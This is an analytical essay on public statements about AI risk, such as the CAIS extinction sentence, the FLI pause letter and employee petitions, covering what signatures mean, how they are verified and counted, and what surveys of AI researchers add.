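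The next words, "should be a global priority", are the statement's only demand. "A priority" means one among several, so a signer can still care more about present harms. Some critics of the pause letter had complained that talk of apocalypse distracted from those harms. When CAIS published its sentence, Time quoted Hendrycks's view that societies can manage several risks at once, including bias, misinformation and cyberattacks. "Global" is less clear. It may mean that the whole world should care, or that governments should act together, and a signer who dislikes treaties can read it the first way. A policymaker once pointed out to a campaigner that the sentence doesn't clearly express support for international cooperation. The campaigner conceded that it could even be read as researchers asking for more funding.

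Signers who agree that reducing the risk should be a "global priority" would contradict themselves if they later called the risk a fantasy, or if they thought it real but opposed spending any public money or effort on it. They could still consistently oppose any single measure. The sentence they signed is compatible with a ban on superintelligence, government licences, legal liability for developers, an international inspectorate, or no new law but much larger grants for safety research. It is also compatible with the belief that a careful company should build powerful AI quickly, before a careless one does. Some of these policies exclude each other, so the number of signers doesn't show how much support any one of them has.

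The sentence ends by placing AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". "Alongside" puts the three in one category without making them equal, and how much action signers are calling for depends on how much the world does about the other two. Readers discussing *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs Top Academics* on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that this may not be much, because governments arguably neglect pandemics and nuclear war as well.

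One of those readers was surprised that the list left out climate change, which they thought the world handles better. Others thought the omission wise. They expected many potential signers to refuse to rank AI with climate change, and feared attacks from the American left for playing down climate change and from the right for borrowing climate politics. CAIS did get the environmentalist Bill McKibben to sign. He told Meyer that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier and that he hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

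Even a 22-word statement can be misread. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed because he agreed with the comparison at the end. He put AI "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, as something to take seriously without panic, and he too thought this "a really low bar". Then he saw headlines such as the BBC's "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn". Two days after the statement was published, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He admitted that he should have focused on the word "extinction", and added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

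The headlines were fair to the sentence, which does presuppose a risk of extinction, but the Center for AI Safety's own publicity was less careful. The heading of its press release put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the size of the dangers, while the sentence compares only the priority they deserve. Hendrycks added in the release that the problem "will require global action" and as much effort as the world's cooperation against nuclear war. The signers had not agreed to these additions. Anyone considering signing a statement should ask to see the press release too, because reporters will read both.

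Meyer suspected that the missing detail was "no doubt a big draw" for Altman and Amodei, since the sentence advertised the power of their technology without limiting what they could do with it. He has a point about the limits. But the Center for AI Safety published the sentence for the modest purpose of opening up discussion and creating "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Knowledge is common when everybody has it and knows that the others have it. Hendrycks told Roose that many researchers had voiced such fears only in private, and that even people in AI believed there were just "a handful of doomers". A vague sentence signed by the right people was enough to correct that belief.

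### Six months

Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) had made specific demands. It called for an immediate pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies couldn't arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also listed seven kinds of longer-term measure, including new regulators, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

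A signer who took every line of the pause letter seriously was endorsing a deadline, a fallback, a standard of proof and a legislative programme, as well as a description of the industry as an "out-of-control race". The letter is much more informative than the CAIS sentence. It was also possible to check whether the companies did what the letter asked, and six months later they had not paused.

The letter did not define its central term, "more powerful than GPT-4", and there was no agreed way to measure it. Nine days after publication, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) suggested in its FAQs that the pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation. FLI staff had drafted the letter in consultation with the heads of several nonprofits and AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign, so they had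 no say in such details. FLI conceded that not all of them agreed with the letter completely, and added "that's OK".

According to Meyer, Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but he then signed a one-sentence statement with no such nuance. This is limited evidence that specific demands deter signers, because the two texts differed in more than their precision. The pause would have stopped work at Altman's own company and at very few others. The heads of the frontier AI companies might well have signed an equally specific demand for something else, such as a large public research fund.

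A specific demand can also be held against people later, including those who never signed it. thezvi declined to sign the pause letter but was glad at first that it existed, and now considers that reaction a mistake. In his account, opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, as if they must all have wanted a pause in 2023. But the letter also gave supporters and critics a definite proposal to argue about, and it got far more public discussion than a general call for caution would have. Later drafters looked for a compromise. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi credits the July 2026 petition with separating preparation for a slowdown from the slowdown itself, so that people who disagreed about the timing could all sign.

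### Objections from people who agree

In 2025 a few campaigners privately circulated a short statement in favour of banning superintelligence to people who had done technical research on AI safety, mostly outside the frontier AI companies. Some of these researchers wanted a ban but declined to sign, and the campaigners published answers to their objections.

Some people objected to an ambiguous term. The campaigners answered that a short text for a large coalition can't satisfy everyone's preferred definition, and that changing a word would mean going back to everyone who had already signed. This explains why the campaigners found the wording hard to change, but it gives a doubtful researcher no reason to sign. One reader of the exchange thought the campaigners should first have asked the researchers they most wanted what they would be willing to sign, then drafted a text from the answers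 and expected several rounds of revision.

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, gave a better defence of ambiguity in the argument over the October 2025 statement. He pointed out that people could rightly demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that a ban on child labour is far easier to implement. Both are right, and the analogy helps only with terms whose clear cases everyone recognises. Hardly anyone doubted that a six-year-old in a coal mine was a child at work, but researchers disagree about which AI project would count as building superintelligence.

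Other researchers wanted a caveat or a favourite concern included, or would have worded the whole statement differently. The campaigners reasonably replied that leaving a point out doesn't deny it, that every addition drives away other signers, and that anyone can publish their caveats separately. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supported the October 2025 statement even though he would have written a different text. This reply doesn't apply if the signer thinks something in the text is false, which the campaigners accepted as a good reason not to sign. Separate caveats also reach fewer people than the statement does. Schneier's name stayed on a list under the word "extinction", even though he had explained himself at length on his blog.

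The campaigners had a weaker reply to the objection "I wouldn't support a permanent ban." They wrote that no ban is permanent, that their text never used the word, and that they had in mind a ban about as hard to overturn as those on human cloning or on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. They admitted that a ban might outlast the danger, as some people think has happened with restrictions on nuclear power. A researcher who worries about this would still be signing a text that doesn't say how the ban could end. The obvious remedy is to include that in the text, as FLI did, and accept complaints like Ball's.

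Some researchers were happy to state facts about AI but thought that a position on policy needed more deliberation. The campaigners replied that policymakers want clear signals from experts and that silence isn't neutral. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection that these researchers may not be competent to judge policy. The campaigners themselves conceded that "expert power" covers only a small part of what a statement might contain. A researcher may know that nobody has a reliable method for controlling superintelligence but have no idea whether a ban could be enforced. Such a researcher could sign as an ordinary citizen, but the signature would then give the ban no special authority, so a purely factual statement would suit them better.

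Doubts about feasibility are easier to answer. Some thought that superintelligence would be "too good to pass up" and that governments would never agree to forgo it. The campaigners pointed out that countries had largely given up human cloning, though it also offered advantages. Whether or not the comparison holds, people can want a ban without expecting governments to agree to one.

Some people still didn't want to put themselves forward, and others thought the safety community should save its limited political influence for a crisis. In response to the worry about influence, the campaigners pointed to the CAIS sentence, which they still found useful in conversations two years later. They argued that a crisis is a bad time to start establishing what experts think. This is partly persuasive, though a text that annoys politicians now could make them less receptive later. For people who disliked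 exposure, the campaigners proposed conditional signing.

### Signing once others have signed

A conditional signer agrees to be named only if certain colleagues also sign, or only if the list reaches a certain length. Hendrycks used such preferences in 2023 without formal conditions. In *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he recalled knowing roughly who would sign alone, who needed to see two or three friends on the list, and who needed seven. He approached them in that order over about a month. He believes that emailing everyone at once "would have completely failed".

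The order in which an organiser asks people to sign can greatly change how many do. Suppose that three people will sign alone, four more will sign once they see three names, and another ten will sign once they see seven. If the organiser emails all seventeen at once with an empty list and accepts only their first answers, only three sign. If the organiser asks them in order, all seventeen sign. If one of the four refuses, the list stops at six names and the last ten never join. The seventeen have almost the same opinions in each case, so a short list may only mean that the organiser asked in the wrong order.

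Organisers can avoid guesswork by using formal conditions. People submit their signatures privately, each stating the minimum number of signers they require, and the organiser publishes only the names whose conditions have been met, so nobody has to go first. This works well for researchers who are afraid of standing alone, but it does little for those who are afraid of their employer, because a manager can still find their names on a long list. Signers also have to trust whoever holds the names. The pause letter spread on social media before FLI meant to publish it, and a similar leak from a conditional list would expose people whose conditions had not been met.

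*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a much stronger version of the idea, in which researchers at the leading AI companies would pledge to walk out together, and the pledge would take effect only when enough of them had joined. The tentative list of companies includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose staff might find it harder to take part. Far fewer people would probably join than would sign a statement conditionally, because they would be risking their jobs rather than some embarrassment.

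Organisers can also protect people by choosing whom to ask. *Data Analysis of the Responses to Professor Abigail Thompson's Statement* (2020) compares three rival letters that mathematicians signed in a dispute over mandatory diversity statements. Letter A appeared on a blog of the American Mathematical Society, where readers shared it hundreds of times. Letter C circulated through selected email chains, mainly to tenured professors, so that colleagues without tenure wouldn't damage their careers by signing. The analysis found that professors at research universities who signed letter C had more citations on average than those who signed letter A, and treated this as a sign of greater merit. But tenured professors have usually had longer to collect citations, so much of the gap may come from who received the letter. The analysis also divided citations by years, but this only partly corrects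 for the difference, because the organisers had still chosen whom to ask.

### Why people signed the pause letter

The best evidence on what signers think is *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper that two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote for a course in spring 2023. They emailed the first hundred signers of the pause letter whose addresses were public. They also emailed nearly all the early signers connected with MIT, because an email from an MIT address was sure to reach them. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signers. People without time for an interview could fill in a longer or a shorter form.

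Almost none of the people they reached had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signer expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at a Northeastern University AI institute, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

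Some signatories did like the proposal. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be "a particularly wise decision" to step back for a while, and the software developer Simon Mendelsohn wanted to give humanity more time to prepare. All the signatories who took part agreed that companies were developing AI too fast. Most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe, and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs, fraud and the power of a few companies. However, James Koppel, a software researcher, would have stopped development beyond GPT-4 altogether because of the risk of extinction. In a summary quoted by MIT News, Will Knight of Wired wrote that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity".

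Their reasons for signing had more to do with the letter's audience than with its contents. Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, wanted to reach regulators and didn't think a thousand signatures would achieve anything by themselves. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected, would have been happy with the public attention even if the moratorium failed. Baeza-Yates thought the letter was mistaken but signed it because its most prominent signatories gave it "a potential for public impact". Vardi valued it as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

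On the forms, respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and an appendix charts the answers to ten of them. The questions usefully separate whether a moratorium is necessary from whether it will happen, and whether the letter reflected the signer's own thoughts from whether its signatories were largely unified in their view of AI. But at most 37 people answered, so two or three different answers would visibly change any of the charts.

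Struckman and Kupiec write that their survey has an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". They reached only early signers, many of whom FLI had invited personally, and they deliberately wrote to more people from MIT. About three quarters of those they emailed did not take part. Those who did may have been unusually keen to explain where they differed from the letter, since signers who agreed with every line had less to add. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when no company had paused, so it was easy for signers to say they had never expected a pause. The paper was not peer reviewed.

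The findings hold despite some of these limitations. Even if everyone who ignored the email had firmly expected a pause, nearly a quarter of the people contacted did not. Vardi's case alone shows that an expert can sign a letter while rejecting most of it. The survey can't show how common that was among the later signers. Struckman and Kupiec put the total number of signers at over 50,000, while the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) gives more than 30,000. Nobody seems to have published a similar survey for the statements of 2025 and 2026, or an experiment on what readers take a signature to mean.

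### Text, direction and attention

A signature can express agreement with the text, agreement with its general direction, or a wish to draw attention to the subject. Koppel and Mendelsohn came closest to agreeing with the pause letter's text, at least with its main demand. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, agreed with its direction. "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this," Rosman said, adding that he had weighed it up and the sentiment was, on average, close to his own. Baeza-Yates and Vardi mostly wanted to draw attention to the problem. FLI's list of signers did not distinguish between these positions.

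Suppose instead that the 1,000 invented researchers behave like Rosman and sign if they accept at least two of the three claims. If their opinions on the claims are independent, 800 of them sign the full text, compared with 315 under the strict rule. Of the 485 additional signers, 315 reject the six-month pause, which is the text's main demand. A reader might take the list as 800 votes for a pause, but only 485 of the signers want one.

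So a long, specific statement can contain a lot of information, while each signature is weak evidence that the signer agrees with any particular line. The pause letter is good evidence that many experts thought AI was moving too fast, but not that they preferred a six-month pause to a two-year one or a new regulator. The CAIS sentence has less text to disagree with, so agreeing with its direction is nearly the same as agreeing with its words, apart from cases like Schneier's. But a signature on it doesn't show how worried the signer was or what they would do about the risk.

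Whether it's honest to sign a statement mainly for attention depends on what readers will assume. Signers who think a demand is unrealistic but would welcome it if it happened mislead almost no one. Signing a demand one believes to be wrong is harder to defend, because the list exists to tell people who supports it, and such a signer should at least make a short public comment. Organisers could help by asking on the form whether signers support the specific proposal or only its general aim, and publishing the two totals beside the names. This would probably give them less impressive numbers to announce, which may be why none of the six main statements since 2023 did it.

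## Checking and counting signatures

When the pause letter became public in March 2023, it listed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a signatory, though he hadn't signed it. Anyone could submit a name through a form on the Future of Life Institute's website, and the institute published names before checking them.

Impostors also signed for Xi Jinping, China's president, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. Xi's entry listed several foreign decorations and misspelled "People's Republic". Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, describes more believable false signatures, with Altman and Bill Gates at the top of the list before the press embargo had lifted. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's vice-president, told him that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and "tightened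 our vetting process". Altman's name then reappeared, and by the next day the rapper Ja Rule seemed to have signed too.

In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute blamed the false signatures on the letter's early leak, after which people had "maliciously" added others to the list. The leak explains why FLI was caught unprepared, but a form that publishes names unchecked would have had the same problem on launch day. The organisers of the Scott Alexander petition avoided this problem in 2020 by reading each name before adding it, which took a few minutes every hour or two.

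FLI quickly deleted the false names, but genuine signers had already lost some credibility. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that they "didn't trust any of it". A Reuters reporter had to confirm separately that Elon Musk had signed.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded by collecting signatures without displaying new ones until its staff had caught up. It has since published rules that require every name on its lists to pass an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and a staff review. FLI reserves the label "verified" for people it has contacted directly or who have publicly announced that they signed. A public announcement is an especially good check because readers can look it up themselves.

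### Identity

An organiser first needs to check that the person named filled in the form. The usual test is to email the signer a link to click. This shows only that the signer can read mail sent to that address, and anyone can open an email account under a name such as Bill Gates.

For its extinction-risk statement two months later, CAIS required signers to confirm through their work email. An address at a university or company is much harder to fake, because the institution issues it to a particular person. CAIS still had to investigate each submission whose address it couldn't confidently match to the person named. The check also delayed genuine signers, some of whom never clicked the confirmation link. CAIS made the email more noticeable and added a warning to the form that the email was coming.

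This kind of checking takes a lot of staff time, and the Statement on Superintelligence attracted more than 100,000 signers. The statement used OpenLetter, a platform that FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn pays for. OpenLetter filters out obvious fakes automatically and then asks signers to judge one another from the details they entered and the social media accounts they linked.

Some of the judges may be trolls, so the platform can't just average their verdicts. Its algorithm builds on a method that Kumar and colleagues published in 2016, in which people rate one another from −1 to 1. The platform's scale runs from −1 for certainly fake to 1 for certainly genuine. Each rater has a reliability between 0 and 1. To score a signer, the algorithm multiplies each rating by the rater's reliability and averages the results. If two raters with a reliability of 0.9 give a signer 1, and a third with a reliability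 of 0.2 gives −1, the score is (0.9 + 0.9 − 0.2) ÷ 3, or about 0.53, compared with 0.33 for a plain average.

A rater's reliability depends on how close their ratings are to the scores of the people they rated, and those scores depend on the reliability of the raters. The computer therefore starts by treating every rater as fully reliable, then recalculates both quantities until they stop changing.

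This method works well against a few trolls among many honest signers. But because it measures reliability by agreement, a large enough group of fake signers who vouched for one another could look reliable. Strangers will also spot a fake Xi Jinping signature at once, but they can't tell whether an unknown "machine learning engineer, Google" exists.

### Employment and duplicates

A current work email address is usually enough to confirm that someone works at a company, but it doesn't confirm their title, and contractors and interns often have one too. This check doesn't work for former employees, who no longer have a work address. It is also risky for people signing a letter that criticises their employer, because the company runs the mail system and could find the confirmation message. Using a private address with other evidence, such as a payslip with the salary blacked out, is safer for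 the signer but slower for the organisers.

The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" required proof of employment from every signer, including those who wanted to stay anonymous. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the organisers say they have no ties to any AI company or political group. Readers have to rely on the organisers' checks for each anonymous entry.

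The organisers deleted anonymous signers' data within 24 hours. This protects signers much better than a promise of confidentiality does, because a hacker, an employer or a court can't obtain records that no longer exist. But it also means that nobody, including the organisers, can check those signatures again. The organisers could have reduced this problem by letting a trusted outsider, such as a journalist or a lawyer, inspect a sample of the evidence before it was deleted.

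Deletion also makes duplicates harder to catch. People sign twice by accident, often from two email addresses, or on purpose to raise the total. Readers can find many of the repeats on a list of names, but if the list is anonymous, the organisers have to compare each new submission with earlier ones, which they can't do once they have erased the earlier ones.

One solution is to keep only a scrambled code computed from each work address, since the same address always produces the same code. But if the code is an ordinary one, anyone with a staff directory could compute the code for every address in it and look for matches. Organisers would need to mix a secret key into the calculation and destroy the key when the letter closes.

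### Publication, correction and withdrawal

Of the names that passed its email check, CAIS published only those it considered noteworthy, because it thought this would give the statement more authority. The length of its list therefore doesn't show how many people signed. Choosing the names took time, and within days a supporter complained that CAIS had added hardly any since the launch and that public attention would soon fade. CAIS accepted that it might have hired more people.

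OpenLetter publishes far more names and uses its signers to decide who goes at the top. Signers judge how notable other signers are, and the platform uses an algorithm based on Chen and colleagues (2013) to combine their judgments. The algorithm turns many pairwise comparisons into a single ranking and gives less weight to erratic judges. Visitors who read only the first screen see the most famous signers, who are not typical of the rest.

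Even careful organisers make mistakes. The pause letter's page gives an email address for people who think the Future of Life Institute added their signature in error. The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" kept a public log of their mistakes, which is better for readers because it shows what kinds of error get through and how often. A list with thousands of names and no recorded mistakes probably hasn't been checked closely.

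Withdrawal differs from correction because the person did sign and later changed their mind. The two are easy to confuse, since someone under pressure from an employer may say they never signed. Organisers should therefore keep named signatories' confirmation emails and record withdrawals separately from errors. OpenLetter lets people delete a signature by writing to the platform. Anonymous signers whose data has been deleted can't show which entry is theirs, but organisers could give each of them a random code when they sign, to send back if they want to withdraw.

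| Statement | What signers had to show | Who appeared on the list | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction-risk statement | Access to a work email address | People above a bar that CAIS set | Readers can't see how many signers fell below the bar |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Details and linked accounts that other signers found credible | The public, with notable people first | A plausible invented person could pass |
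| "We Will Not Be Divided" | Proof of employment | Employees, by name or as "Anonymous" | Nobody can recheck an anonymous signer after the deletion |

None of these checks would show that an organisation had authorised a signature in its own name, which only the organisation can confirm.

### Why one letter has several totals

The pause letter's page displayed 31,810 signatures in August 2026, but Struckman and Kupiec had given a total of over 50,000 less than two months after publication. The form was still open in 2026, so the later total should have been larger. Either FLI deleted thousands of names, or the earlier figure includes signatures that people submitted and FLI never published.

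Numbers from the first week make the second explanation more likely. Gorrell saw just over 1,100 names on the page when FLI stopped adding to it, while Vice reported that more than 30,000 people had signed. If both of the later totals are right, fewer than two thirds of submissions reached the public list. The others could be fakes, duplicates, people who never clicked the link, or names that nobody reviewed. The letter's page has no breakdown, so the published number is safer to quote.

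The Statement on Superintelligence had more than 700 signatories on its first day, according to CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*. Soon afterwards the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000, and by August 2026 FLI's website showed 134,015. These figures are compatible, but they describe different groups. The first signatories had presumably heard from the organisers before the launch, while nearly everyone since then has been a member of the public who found the form. The description "More than 134,000 people, including Nobel laureates" is accurate, but it wrongly suggests that the laureates are typical of the signatories.

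For "We Will Not Be Divided", the number of signers depended mostly on when they were counted. Axios counted just over 200 on Thursday at 5:30 p.m. in California, when it was already Friday morning in Singapore. Lee (2026), a Business Insider reporter in Singapore, counted 223 "as of Friday", so the two counts may be only hours apart. By Saturday the total had tripled, according to a blog post, *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026).

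| Date of count | Google | OpenAI | Total | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2026, 5:30 p.m. Pacific time | over 160 | over 40 | over 200 | Axios |
| 27 February | 176 | 47 | 223 | Lee |
| Between the counts above and below | almost 400 | the rest | over 450 | Engadget |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 | *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* |
| 10 March | not given | not given | nearly 900 | Nolan |

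The reports also differ on who could sign. Lee wrote that the petition invited current and former employees, but Engadget described all the signers as current employees. The difference affects any calculation of the percentage who signed, because including former staff adds everyone who has ever left Google to the eligible population.

About half of the 450 verified signers had chosen to stay anonymous by the time of Engadget's count, so a reporter who counted only the published names would have found roughly 225. Either figure is fine if the report says what it counts. Organisers could prevent most confusion between the two by publishing a dated line such as "450 verified current employees, of whom 225 are named".

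### What share signed

Google's parent company, Alphabet (2025), reported 187,103 employees at the end of June 2025, so Lee's 176 Google signers were 0.09% of the workforce. Axios put OpenAI at fewer than 10,000 people, so the company's 47 signers were at least 0.47% of its workforce, about five times the Google share.

A larger share of OpenAI's staff than of Alphabet's works on AI models. Alphabet's headcount includes people who sell advertising, maintain data centres and work on self-driving cars, many of whom have little to do with AI models and may not have known about the letter. The difference in signing rates therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI's staff were five times as worried.

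An earlier letter shows how much the percentage of people who signed depends on who counts as eligible. In May 2024, 200 employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, urged it to drop its military contracts. They were about 5% of the division, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had 179,582 employees that June, so the signatories were 0.11% of its staff. The division is the better choice because the letter came from its staff and concerned their work. Since supporters will prefer the higher figure and Google the lower one, the choice is easier to defend if the organisers announce who is eligible before they start collecting signatures.

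People often quote large signature totals without saying how many people were eligible to sign. The best-known example is the Oregon Petition, which urged the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. The chemist Arthur Robinson circulated it in 1998 and again in 2007. Its organizers claimed more than 31,000 signatories with scientific training, including about 9,000 with doctorates, and opponents of climate policy presented the petition as proof that scientists were divided. Critics questioned whether all the names were real.

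Even if every signature was valid, the 31,000 signatories were about 0.3% of those eligible, because anyone with a bachelor's degree in science, engineering or medicine could sign, and well over ten million Americans had one. Few of the signatories studied the climate. The total sounds like a large part of the scientific community only because most people don't know how many science graduates there are.

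Saying that 99.7% of scientists rejected the Oregon Petition would also be wrong, because most of them probably never saw it. By 28 February, the Google signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" were also about 0.3% of their company, which doesn't mean that the other 99.7% were happy to help with mass surveillance. The Oregon Petition did mislead people about scientific opinion, but the evidence for that comes from surveys of climate scientists and their published research, which show overwhelming agreement that humans are warming the planet. The low percentage shows only that the petition was no evidence against that agreement.

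### From a count to an opinion

A person's name reaches a list only if they could sign, heard about the statement, agreed with it and were willing to sign. The number of signatures is therefore a product of four quantities:

signatures = eligible population × share reached × share agreeing × share of those willing to sign

The share agreeing is a share of the people reached, and the last term is the share of those who agree that would actually sign. Someone who wants to know what employees think is interested only in the share agreeing, which is

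share agreeing = (signatures ÷ eligible population) ÷ (share reached × share of those willing to sign)

On 27 February, 176 of Google's 187,103 employees, or 0.094%, had signed the letter. Estimating how many of those who saw it agreed also requires the share of employees it reached and the share of those agreeing who were willing to sign. Nobody has published either figure, so a reader has to guess them. If the letter had reached 2% of employees and 25% of those who agreed were willing to sign, about 19% of the employees who saw it agreed (0.094% ÷ 0.5%). If it had reached 10% and half of those agreeing would sign, only about 2% agreed (0.094% ÷ 5%).

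| Share reached | Share of those agreeing who would sign | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 94% |
| 2% | 25% | 19% |
| 10% | 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 100% | 0.09% |

People who say that "only 0.09% of Google agrees" are assuming the last row, which is unrealistic for a letter that had been public for about a day. The other rows are all at least possible. The same 176 signatures could come from a workforce where almost everyone supports the letter or almost no one does.

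The count still rules out some combinations of reach and willingness to sign. If the letter had reached only 1% of employees and only 5% of those who agreed were willing to sign, it would have drawn about 94 signatures even if everyone it reached agreed. The list has 176, so at least one of those two percentages must be too low.

Reach and willingness can also change a total quickly while opinions stay the same. The number of Google signers grew from 176 to 573 in about two days. News coverage could easily have raised the share of employees who had seen the letter from 2% to 6.5%, which would account for the whole increase. It's very unlikely that support for the letter more than tripled in that time. Willingness probably also rose as the list grew and after Altman told OpenAI's employees on that Friday that their company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic.

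Anonymity also affects people's willingness to sign. If the half of signers who withheld their names would have refused to sign openly, the letter would have had half as many signatures without the anonymous option, even though the group's views were the same. Signature totals alone therefore can't show which of two letters had more support if their anonymity rules differed, even at the same company in the same week.

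The formula makes two simplifications. It assumes that nobody signs without agreeing, although some signers of the pause letter did roughly that. The share agreeing also covers only people who heard about the letter, and they are seldom typical of the rest because colleagues forward petitions to people they expect to be sympathetic. If 19% of the first employees to see the letter agreed with it, the share across all of Google might well have been lower.

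The estimate becomes much more precise when an organiser can show that nearly everyone eligible saw the statement. If all 40 members of a team receive the statement by email and 20 sign it, then at least half the team agrees, assuming that people sign only what they believe. This minimum doesn't depend on a guess about how willing people are to sign, though the other 20 may include people who agree and stayed silent. Organisers can get closer to this position by recording how many eligible people they contacted, which takes little effort, but hardly any of them publish that number.

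For some purposes, what matters is how many people agree, not what share of the group they make up. "We Will Not Be Divided" said that the Pentagon's strategy would work only "if none of us know where the others stand", and a Google engineer who thought they were alone learned that at least 175 colleagues felt the same way. An executive wondering whether a contract might lead to resignations also needs to know how many determined opponents there are, and perhaps which teams they work in. A list of signatures is good evidence on such questions if the checks were sound, but it is poor evidence for the claim that "Google employees oppose" something.

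### What a survey adds

Survey researchers choose whom to ask and record the answers of people who disagree. A petition records only the people who sign it, so readers cannot tell opponents from people who are undecided or have never heard of it.

People who volunteer can differ greatly from people a researcher selects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the views of a Harvard audience before an event on AI existential risk. On average, the audience put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 50.5%. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a very similar question, and their average was 16.2%. The medians were even further apart, at 5% for the researchers and between 40% and 60% for the audience.

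Self-selection is one possible reason for the difference, since people who give up an evening to hear about AI and extinction are likely to be more worried about it than most. There are other possible reasons too. Most of the audience may not have been AI researchers, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced a great deal in the two years or more between the surveys. Still, an organiser who passed a petition round that hall would have collected plenty of signatures while learning very little about the views of people outside it.

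The research group AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey, writing to people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. It received 2,778 responses, though not everyone answered every question. The response rate was 15%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so the group must have contacted roughly 18,500 people. With that many responses, the error from random sampling is about two percentage points.

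The 85% who didn't respond are a much bigger problem. Roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10% or more. If researchers with this view were three times as likely to respond as the others, the true share would be only 18%. Of every 100 researchers, the 18 worried ones would then count as 54, which is about 40% of 54 + 82. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by offering payment and saying little in its invitations about the survey's subject. Researchers who don't know that a survey is about extinction can't choose to answer it for that reason. A threefold difference therefore seems too pessimistic, but nobody can rule out a smaller one.

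A newer and larger survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues, got about 4,250 responses, but only 4% of those contacted took part. AI Impacts also criticizes the researchers for not explaining clearly how they chose whom to ask and for excluding a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts isn't a neutral judge of a rival survey, but the difference in response rates is large and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Until someone repeats the newer survey with a better response rate, the 2023 survey is the stronger guide to what AI researchers think, even though AI has changed greatly since then.

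Surveys can also mislead through their questions. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* summarises the newer survey and answers its title with "our survey suggests not", because only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. This is consistent with the 2023 results, since a researcher can think that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

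A survey would have been the right way to find out what Google's staff thought in February 2026. If 400 employees chosen at random had all answered, the result would have been accurate to within about five percentage points, whereas the 176 voluntary signatures were consistent with almost any level of support. The survey could also have asked whether people had heard of the letter and whether they would sign it, supplying the two numbers missing from the formula. But only Google has a full list of its employees, and it had little reason to commission a poll that might embarrass it during negotiations with the Pentagon. Staff might also have distrusted their employer's promise of confidentiality.

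## How an organisation decides whether to endorse

Google endorses a statement only if someone with the authority to commit the company decides that it does, regardless of how many employees agree with the statement. Organisations that receive many requests for endorsement often have a sign-on policy, a set of written rules on who may add the organisation's name to a statement drafted by others, and on what grounds. Some of the clearest published examples come from small American nonprofits. These policies were written for issues like elections, rivers or nursing, but a request to endorse an AI statement would go through the same steps.

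### From the request to the decision

The League of Women Voters of Minnesota, a nonpartisan group that works on elections and civic participation, adopted its *Sign-On* policy in February 2020. Anyone who wants the League to join a letter fills in an online form. They must cite the League position that justifies signing, explain what would happen if the League didn't sign, and flag any legal or technical arguments, with supporting documents. The civic engagement director forwards the request to the advocacy chair, who can approve it alone, and to the executive director, who can step in if the chair can't answer in time. The League asks for at least three business days and doesn't promise to meet shorter deadlines.

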